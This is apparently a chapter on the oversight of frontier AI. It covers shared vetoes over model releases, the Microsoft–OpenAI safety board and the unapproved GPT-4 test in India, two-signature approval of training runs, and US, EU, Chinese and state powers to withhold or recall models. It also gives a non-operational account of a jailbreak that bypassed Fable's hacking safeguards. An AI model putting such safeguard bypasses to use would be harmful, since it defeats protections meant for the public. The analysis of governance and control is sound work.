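The holder of a veto needs information to judge the model, preferably through its own access and not just a summary by people who want approval. Having a veto does not guarantee having that information, or the reverse. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board after the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and soon reinstated him. Microsoft could listen to the board but not block its decisions. A holder with a vote and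 no information is in a worse position, because it shares the blame for decisions it cannot assess.

A veto rule with a deadline may treat a partner's silence as consent or as refusal. If silence counts as consent after ten days, the developer can send 2,000 pages of test results on the first day, hoping the partner won't finish reading them in time. If silence counts as refusal, the partner can delay a release by doing nothing, perhaps to get a better price. The rules may also let someone else, such as the chief executive or a court, override the veto.

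A veto can be a written rule or a physical or technical lock. A written veto works through the compliance condition G − pC < S like any other rule, so its strength depends on the chance of detection (p) and the loss that follows (C). A lock prevents the target from getting the gain from proceeding (G) unless the holder consents or the target finds a way around the lock. It works without a court, but it blocks the target just as firmly when the holder is wrong to withhold consent.

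### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, when Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner and supplier of computing power. Microsoft (2023) described how the board worked in a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain.

The two companies defined capability thresholds, and when a model reached one, the board had to review it before its first release, or before either company deployed it further downstream. For the review, staff documented the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The documents also covered adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and outside evaluations "as appropriate". The board's review also covered capability discovery, an attempt to find out what the model could do. Microsoft then reviewed the model separately inside each product,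 where it could add protections such as content filters and measure whether they worked.

A capability-based trigger is sensible because a developer cannot avoid it by calling a powerful new model a minor update. The second review is also useful, since a product can create dangers that the model alone does not.

Microsoft's account of the board gives no threshold values, no deadline and no rule for what happens when the companies disagree, so outsiders cannot tell whether one company's objection could stop a release on its own or who could overrule it. The board's review came before release or deployment, so it did not restrain training. The two companies that hoped to sell the model supplied most of the board's evidence.

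### The test in India

Microsoft named GPT-4 as one of the models the board had reviewed. About a year before that statement, Microsoft had tested the unreleased model on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance.

Windows Central relayed a Wall Street Journal report that treated the test as a serious breach. Then, in April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), the two journalists drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway.

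Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they did. The claim that the board had not approved the test, however, rests on insiders' accounts and documents, and some of those insiders have interests of their own. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the memos behind the investigation came from staff including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both left to found competing companies. Still, several accounts agree that the board had not approved the test.

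In India, OpenAI needed to restrain Microsoft, its large investor, though one might have expected the reverse, and it had almost no means of doing so. Microsoft already had the model on its own servers, so OpenAI could not switch it off. OpenAI could have protested, but it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. The chance of detection was high, since OpenAI knew enough to object, but the penalty was close to zero.

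OpenAI's directors might have taken the breach more seriously if they had heard about it in time. One director, Tasha McCauley, learned of the test informally after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it. Madhyamam quotes Jacob Hilton, a researcher, as saying that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

### What reviewers and directors heard

The India test was one of at least two times that OpenAI's directors lacked accurate information about the joint board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later found out that the joint board had approved only one.

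At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered no (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

Her testimony is about what Altman told her and does not establish that OpenAI released a model without a review. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer went further, claiming that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without one. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, said that if this were true, a board could not accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). But the suit was about whether OpenAI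 had betrayed its founding as a nonprofit, so we can learn little from the verdict about any one safety review.

A veto is weak if its holder learns about releases only from the person who wants them. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. A company could reduce the problem by having engineers notify reviewers directly. It could also set up its release software to keep a new model from users until the reviewers have signed a record of approval. An executive could still order someone to bypass the software, but would need that person's help and would leave a trace.

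### A panel to verify a claim of AGI

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The panel's purpose was narrower than a veto over the most dangerous systems.

Several of Microsoft's rights lasted only until AGI. According to TelecomTalk, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to programmers through its Azure cloud would end with AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to announce AGI early, and Microsoft had one to deny it. The panel prevented OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights by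 declaring AGI on its own.

Neither company would have had to pause, whatever the panel decided. OpenAI could still have trained, used and sold the system if the panel had rejected a claim. Microsoft would have lost income if the panel had accepted one, but it would have kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including those made after AGI, under agreed safety guardrails. Another clause came closer to restraining releases by allowing OpenAI to publish open-weight models only if they met certain safety and capability standards.

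By September 2026 OpenAI was announcing its latest model for Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's, so the exclusive arrangement did not survive in its original form. A safety rule that depended on the panel's finding could be renegotiated in the same way.

### OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation in the same month, which means its directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the change in court. They let it proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions, which Delaware set out in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding.

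The conditions strengthened the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees safety practices in the development and deployment of models, and it can require OpenAI to reduce a risk. It can even halt the release of a model that is within the company's own risk thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

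The committee has explicit power to halt releases. It might use its wider authority over safety practices to make OpenAI interrupt a training run or stop using a model internally, but the wording is less clear for those cases, and managers who wanted to continue could dispute the committee's authority.

The committee is only partly independent. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not on the for-profit company's board but attends its meetings as an observer. When the new structure began, the other members sat on both boards. Kolter has declined to say whether the committee has ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. If it never has, it may have received only safe models, settled its objections early, or been weak, and outsiders cannot tell which.

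Neither attorney general received a vote on releases. If the committee approves a model that California considers reckless, the memorandum does not let California reverse that decision. The state officials can demand information, object to changes in governance, and go to court if they think OpenAI has broken its commitments or misused charitable assets. Their influence was greatest before the reorganisation, when OpenAI needed them not to object. Undoing the reorganisation now would harm those who invested in good faith, and a judge would hesitate to order that over one disputed release.

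The officials can raise C, the loss from ignoring the committee in the compliance condition, but they have little effect on what the committee decides. The White House accord of September 2026 promises safety committees on other developers' boards, and the same will be true of those committees unless someone outside the company can see their decisions.

### How Britain lost its say over the bomb

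The clearest historical example of a shared veto is the Quebec Agreement, which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed on 19 August 1943. The United States and Britain agreed not to use an atomic bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. They also agreed not to share information about the bomb with third parties without each other's consent, and set up a joint committee in Washington to manage the work.

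Britain had started serious research first, and it could offer scientists and access to uranium. It wanted to rejoin an American project that had begun to shut it out. On 4 July 1945, Britain's representative on the joint committee recorded its consent to the use of the bomb against Japan. Churchill had approved this with little discussion, and the United States had already done most of the planning. The United States formally obtained the consent it needed, but Britain had neither the information nor the wish to use its veto.

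The agreement broke down after the war. It was a secret promise between two leaders, and most members of Congress did not know of it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut off nearly all sharing of nuclear information. In 1947, leading senators were appalled to learn that a foreign government could in theory forbid an American nuclear attack. Britain, which needed American economic aid, gave up the right of consent in January 1948 in return for limited technical cooperation, and let the United States have a larger share of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. The cooperation disappointed the British, who had already decided to build their own bomb.

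Britain's veto had rested on what it could contribute in 1943. By 1948 the United States had its own bombs, factories and trained staff, and no longer needed British help. An AI company that gains a veto by supplying money or chips should likewise expect to lose it once the developer finds other suppliers. The agreement was also secret, and Congress felt no obligation to respect a promise it had never seen. Britain had never had physical control of the weapons either, so if the United States had ignored the agreement, it could only have complained.

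### Keys held by two governments

Britain had more control over the Thor missiles that the United States stationed in England from 1958 to 1963. British crews operated the missiles, and American officers kept control of the nuclear warheads. Launching an armed missile took two keys, one British and one American, so either government could prevent a launch by withholding its key.

Control of the warheads was less secure elsewhere. In 1960, members of a congressional committee visited NATO bases and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with a single American sentry on guard. Officially, only the president could release those weapons, but a determined crew might have overpowered the sentry. The United States then developed permissive action links, which are locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for nuclear weapons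 in Europe.

When American cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common, in southern England, in 1983, Britain this time had no key with which to block a launch. Margaret Thatcher's government said that the United States had offered one if Britain bought the missiles, and that it had preferred not to pay. It relied instead on an understanding from the early 1950s that the two countries would decide jointly on any use of American bases in Britain in an emergency. That may have been enough between close allies, but many people in Britain doubted it, and the government could not prove them wrong without a physical means of blocking a launch.

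A veto covers only the systems included in the agreement. Britain could have used its key to keep a Thor missile on the ground, but not to stop an American bomber in Nebraska. Similarly, if two parties share control of one AI data centre, the owner can move the work to another unless the agreement covers that one too.

### Two signatures for a training run

Researchers have suggested similar arrangements for computing. Before starting a training run above an agreed size, the developer would describe it to two reviewers, such as a company and a regulator, or two rival governments. To approve it, each reviewer would provide a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The cluster's control system, or eventually the chips themselves, would start the run only after checking both signatures.

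The approval could also expire. Suppose a run takes 100 days and each approval covers ten. If testing halfway through shows a dangerous ability, either reviewer can refuse to renew, and the run continues for at most ten more days. A single approval at the start would leave them no way to react. The system would need to count related jobs together so that a developer couldn't split a large run into pieces that each fall below the limit.

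An operator can already build an approval check into the software that schedules work in a data centre, but the operator can also remove it. Stronger versions would have to wait for tamper-resistant chips. Even a check that nobody could bypass would cover only its own cluster, so a developer could copy a checkpoint to a cluster without one and continue working there.

Between rival states, the holder of a key might refuse approval to hurt the other side's economy. If each state held a key to the other's largest clusters, the risk of retaliation might discourage this abuse, but one quarrel could stop both countries' AI work. A state that wants a pause would welcome that, but most governments would see it as a reason never to hand over a key. The idea therefore seems more promising between a company and a regulator, or for new data centres that two allies build together.

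### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly clears a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time and wrongly blocks a safe one 10 per cent of the time, and either can veto a release. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly clear a dangerous model only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), but at least one will wrongly block a safe model 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If they always make the same errors, the rates stay at 20 and 10 per cent, as with a single reviewer.

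| Rule | Dangerous model released | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two can veto, errors independent | 4% | 19% |
| Either of two can veto, errors half correlated | 12% | 14.5% |
| Either of two can veto, errors coincide | 20% | 10% |
| Both must object, errors independent | 36% | 1% |

Whether the second veto is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous models are. If ten of 100 models are dangerous, one reviewer releases two dangerous models on average and blocks nine safe ones, while two independent reviewers release 0.4 and block 17.1. The second veto therefore prevents 1.6 dangerous releases but blocks 8.1 more safe models, so it is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful block. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, the harm has to be about 56 times as great. The harm from releasing a model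 that could help someone make a biological weapon easily exceeds that threshold, but the harm from releasing one that sometimes gives bad legal advice may not.

These figures are for one review per model. If a developer can resubmit a dangerous model unchanged, and the reviewers judge it independently each time, the chance of approval rises from 4 per cent with one attempt to about 11.5 per cent with three. A veto should therefore stand until the developer shows what it has changed.

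Much of the benefit of a second reviewer comes from it making different mistakes from the first. Microsoft and OpenAI both expected to profit from GPT-4 and relied on documents written by their own teams, so they probably made nearly the same errors. An assessor with its own tests, its own access to the model and no income that depends on the release would add more, even if it were somewhat less skilled. A competitor would also make different errors, but it would benefit from delaying the release. If it wrongly blocked 40 per cent of safe models, it and the first reviewer together would block 46 per cent, and the developer would soon look for a way round them.

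The developer may find a way around the review anyway, as Microsoft did in India. Suppose it skips the review for one dangerous model in four. Even if two independent reviewers together miss only 4 per cent of the dangerous models they review, 25 + 0.75 × 4 = 28 per cent of dangerous models reach the public, more than with a single reviewer whom the developer cannot avoid. Adding a third reviewer would lower this only to about 26 per cent.

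## Government orders to withhold or withdraw a model

An order from a developer's own government, backed by fines and prison sentences, is much harder to ignore than a partner's safety review. In June 2026 the United States gave Anthropic such an order, and within hours the company withdrew its two newest models from every customer. Congress has never passed a law for stopping the release of a dangerous AI model, so the government used export controls. The European Union and China do have laws that can keep a model off the market.

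### Voluntary access before release

By May 2026 the five leading American developers had all agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department testing body, test their models before release (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. The agreements are voluntary and Congress has given CAISI no permanent legal standing, so a developer that disliked its findings could release the model anyway.

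On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a second voluntary arrangement, this one focused on hacking. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* summarises the terms. A developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, though officials had earlier considered 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered, using classified tests that several agencies had 60 days to develop. The developer and the government can also jointly choose which partners get the model early.

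By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Mondaq still expects developers to feel some obligation to take part, because refusing could harm their reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

When Anthropic launched its new models on 9 June, a week after the president signed the order, the government had no finished procedure for reviewing them, because the agencies did not finish the framework until early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

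### The launch and Amazon's report

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic considers Mythos better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

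Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had warned that testers would probably find narrower ones.

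Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to bypass some of the safeguards against misuse for hacking. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed it with US officials on 12 June, the day of the order. People familiar with the conversation said he had raised broader concerns about frontier models and had not singled out Anthropic. Amazon declined to give details.

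It is unclear how much Jassy's intervention mattered. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the decision to the government's own assessment of the risks and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House.

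### How a ban on foreigners shut the models for everyone

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A person close to the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

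Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. A customer's billing address would not have helped much, since an American company may employ foreigners in the same office. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many companies also build models into internal tools and automated systems that send requests without anyone logging in to Anthropic's service. Anthropic would have had to know who was behind each request. It switched off both models for everyone that evening and left its older models running.

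Over the weekend Anthropic flew a technical team to Washington. During the two weeks of negotiation that followed, it trained a new classifier to block the method Amazon had found. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, in which he found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

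Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* lists Anthropic's commitments in Lutnick's final letter. The company agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future model releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company promised the government earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the government's testers, computing power for their research, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

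Anthropic did not publicly promise to wait for government approval before releasing a model. If CAISI objects to its next model, the company can still release it, but it now knows how the government may respond.

### The legal authority

The order was an "is informed" letter. BIS can use these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

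Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence uses and users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That regulation is a poor basis for barring civilians from other countries, such as a Canadian accountant. Commerce also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

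A more basic question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export at all. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Fable user receives answers but never the weights or the source code, and BIS had itself said that potential access to a technology is not a release. A similar doubt later arose over its November rule on rented computing power.

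Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the authority plausible but doubts that it reaches that far. He separates three things the government might control. The weights fit the law best, but they stay on servers that Anthropic controls, so limiting access to them would affect few people besides the company's foreign employees. Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. A ban on all foreign use is harder to defend, and the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep dangerous answers from foreign users. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law already covered it.

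The government could answer that using a model can transfer technology indirectly, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

No court is known to have ruled on these arguments before the order ended. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the directive went beyond what export-control law allows. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for a court to decide.

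Anthropic had good reason to comply before arguing. Wilful violations of the Export Control Reform Act carry penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. The Act also exempts BIS from the usual rules for challenging agency decisions in court, so a company usually has to show that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. A court challenge takes time, and Anthropic was losing sales every day. A government can therefore use a legally doubtful power effectively as long as the order ends before a court can review it.

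### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chairs a presidential science council, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had shown a serious way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He accused the company of putting a consumer product before safety, and said the administration wanted Fable back in service as soon as Anthropic fixed it.

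Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that the software flaws involved were minor and already known. In its later tests, several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Anthropic argued that a single narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps. It said that applying the same standard to every developer would in effect stop new releases.

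That last claim is somewhat exaggerated. Suppose testers find one narrow bypass after every 30 days of service, and each repair takes the model offline for 18 days, as in June. The model would be unavailable for 18 of every 48 days, or a little over a third of the time. That would not end releases, but few businesses would build a product on such a service.

The two accounts differ most on what the government asked for before it sent the letter. Sacks said Anthropic refused to fix a safety problem, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence. Neither side has published a record of the conversations, and the government has not published a technical assessment. Anthropic's comparison with other models is useful evidence, but the company chose and ran those tests itself.

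### Why the order drew criticism

The order did not apply to OpenAI's leading models, although they had comparable abilities. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, said the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities. An attacker who wanted only the abilities described in Amazon's report could have switched to another model. The restriction makes more sense if officials feared that the bypass might give access to Mythos's stronger abilities, but Anthropic denies that it did.

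The Irish Times, citing people close to the matter, reported that agencies within the Commerce Department had also tested Fable and approved it for launch days earlier. New evidence can justify reversing an approval, and testers can miss things even in thousands of hours. But this reversal happened without the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence application receives. Kessler told the House committee that the rules did not require that review.

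Many people suspected a political motive because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's limits on military use. The administration said the matters were unrelated, but Pete Hegseth weakened that claim by writing that "every passing day" proved his department right to have thrown Anthropic out. A wish to punish Anthropic would explain why the government left the company's competitors alone, but so would the fact that Amazon's report concerned Fable. Commerce later lifted the order in return for security measures that had little to do with the Pentagon's demands, which is some evidence against revenge as the main motive.

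Critics also thought export controls were the wrong tool. Toner argued that the order took the models away from allies just when they needed them for cyber defence. Rozenshtein noted that the order could have slowed the repair, since it barred some of the researchers who might have worked on the fix. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted in Japan Today, said a functioning administration would simply have asked for more tests or safeguards before the release.

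A decision in Washington cut off U.S. allies' access to a frontier model in one evening. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, responded that the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*.

Anthropic had itself asked for government to have the power to block releases. Days before the letter, Amodei wrote that government should be able to do so if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic objected to the procedure and the evidence, and was largely right on both. A government that suspects a dangerous flaw may have to act within hours, but it can publish its reasons soon afterwards, set a date for review and apply the same test to similar models.

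### What the order achieved

The order kept Fable from the public for 18 days and led to a narrower safeguard, a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic says the rare answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need, and it also monitors accounts for misuse. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

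According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the case for an emergency recall was weak, unless other agencies had evidence that CAISI lacked.

The order had a larger effect on the government's bargaining position. Before June, a developer could decline voluntary testing and risk little more than bad publicity. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the procedure in the executive order. This threat raised C, the loss a developer expects from refusing, in the compliance condition G − pC < S. The chance of detection, p, was already close to 1 because anyone can see whether a public model is online.

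Public evidence cannot show whether the order prevented an attack. Nobody has shown that criminals or a foreign government used the bypass before 12 June, but they would have had good reason to hide it. People outside the talks also don't know whether Anthropic would have trained the new classifier just as quickly after a private request. The order left the weights intact and let Anthropic's American staff keep using both models, so it did not protect against dangers arising inside the company.

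### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, the White House took a gentler approach with OpenAI. On 24 June Sam Altman told his staff that the government had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", he said, as quoted by Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

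Altman said that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The company had a commercial interest in a wider launch, but the objection is serious. Suppose two competing banks apply for early access and officials approve only one. That bank can find and repair flaws in its systems weeks before the other, which may never learn why it was refused.

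No customer had yet built a product on GPT-5.6, so restricting it caused much less disruption than recalling Fable. Access could then expand as testers gained confidence. A preview also gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers can use the model. But limiting access to a short list of users only delays most of the risk unless someone uses the extra time to improve the safeguards.

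The request was informal, and OpenAI could in theory have refused, but refusing would have been risky because the request came twelve days after the order to Anthropic. The informality also made the request harder to challenge. A company can ask a court whether a licence requirement is lawful, but a court has less to review when the company has agreed to a request. Because the request was informal, the public also cannot easily learn which customers officials rejected.

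### The European Commission's power to recall

The European Union's AI Act explicitly empowers the European Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office would normally proceed in several steps.

The EU's AI Office can first ask the developer for documents and other information. It can evaluate the model itself if these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the model may pose a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through the developer's interface, or to its source code. A scientific panel that advises the Commission can prompt an evaluation by sending an alert about a model.

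The Commission can then discuss the problem with the developer, which may offer to fix it. The Commission may accept the offer and make it legally binding. Otherwise it can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this is formally a request, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can defend itself before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

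Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes such a measure, though it can act sooner in urgent cases. If the Commission had followed the normal procedure for Amazon's report, Fable would have stayed online for at least two more weeks, almost as long as it was offline. During that delay, a developer could correct a mistaken finding, but an attacker could also exploit a real flaw. The Commission has not had this power long enough to show how it would use the urgency exception.

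The Commission can remove a model only from the European market, so a developer could comply and continue to serve customers elsewhere. A developer might also choose not to release a model in Europe at all, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models, citing uncertain regulation. An EU order can therefore protect Europeans from some misuse without doing much to stop the project.

### Approval before release in China

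China requires developers to get approval before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The developer assesses its own model and applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials examine the application and may test the model before adding it to the public register. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the public until the end of August, after receiving approval.

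A 2024 technical standard shows what the assessment covers. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer. Much of the standard concerns political content, discrimination and the rights of individuals. A model could pass these tests and still be able to help with a sophisticated cyberattack.

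Advance approval makes a recall less likely, because the developer cannot build a large public following before officials have seen the model. If problems appear later, regulators can order corrections and suspend the service. The rules do not apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not require approval for internal use.

Critics of approval requirements worry that officials will delay useful products and favour well-connected companies. China has approved hundreds of services, so its procedure has not prevented a large AI industry. But China's example shows only that a state with wide power over companies and the internet can control public releases. It is little evidence of whether officials can recognise a dangerous frontier model.

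### What American states can require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger.

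The Act does not give California the power to approve or recall a model. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of a company above the threshold. The duty to follow a published plan could still matter, because the state can penalise a company that promises to withhold any model that fails a certain test and then releases one that failed. A company can reduce the risk of a penalty by writing a vaguer plan.

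An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before training a model, to build in the ability to shut it down. It would also have let the attorney general ask a court to stop dangerous conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published plans and reports, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits the ban. Illinois has also chosen reports and audits over approval of releases.

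These laws can inform someone who does have the power to stop a model. An incident report to California might lead a customer to cancel a contract or a federal agency to act. If neither responds, the developer can file an accurate report about a dangerous model and keep selling it.

### How little reaches training and internal use

Most of these powers begin when a developer offers a model to other people, as the table shows.

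| Authority | Can it stop a release? | What it can do about training or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| US export-control order | Yes, if the courts accept that access is an export | Bar foreign employees from using the model |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No, access for testing is voluntary | Test a finished model that the developer chooses to share |
| European Commission | Yes, within the EU market | Require notice of very large models, but no clear power to halt training |
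| China's internet regulator | Yes, for public services in mainland China | Nothing under the generative AI rules if the developer offers no public service |
| California | No | Require summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York and Illinois | No | Mostly obtain information, through reports or audits |

EU rules come closest to giving a regulator early notice of a training run. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model before its training ends. But the AI Act excludes most research and development done before a model reaches the market, and the power to withdraw a model applies to models already on the market. A developer that uses a model only for its own research, and sells no service based on it, may fall outside that power.

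California requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries rest on the developers' own judgement, and the state cannot order a company to stop using a model. The June order did restrict internal use at Anthropic, but it did so according to staff members' citizenship, so an American engineer could have kept running Mythos on the company's most sensitive research while a Canadian colleague could not.

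To stop a dangerous training run, an American official would therefore have to interpret another law broadly or persuade the developer to stop. Export controls might work against a run with many foreign researchers, because a licence requirement on the weights could keep them from working on the model. The developer could replace them with Americans, but it would lose time and some of its best people. A government that wants to stop a project during training needs a law authorizing it to do so and a way to learn what the developer is training.

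## Information sharing, outside evaluators and auditors

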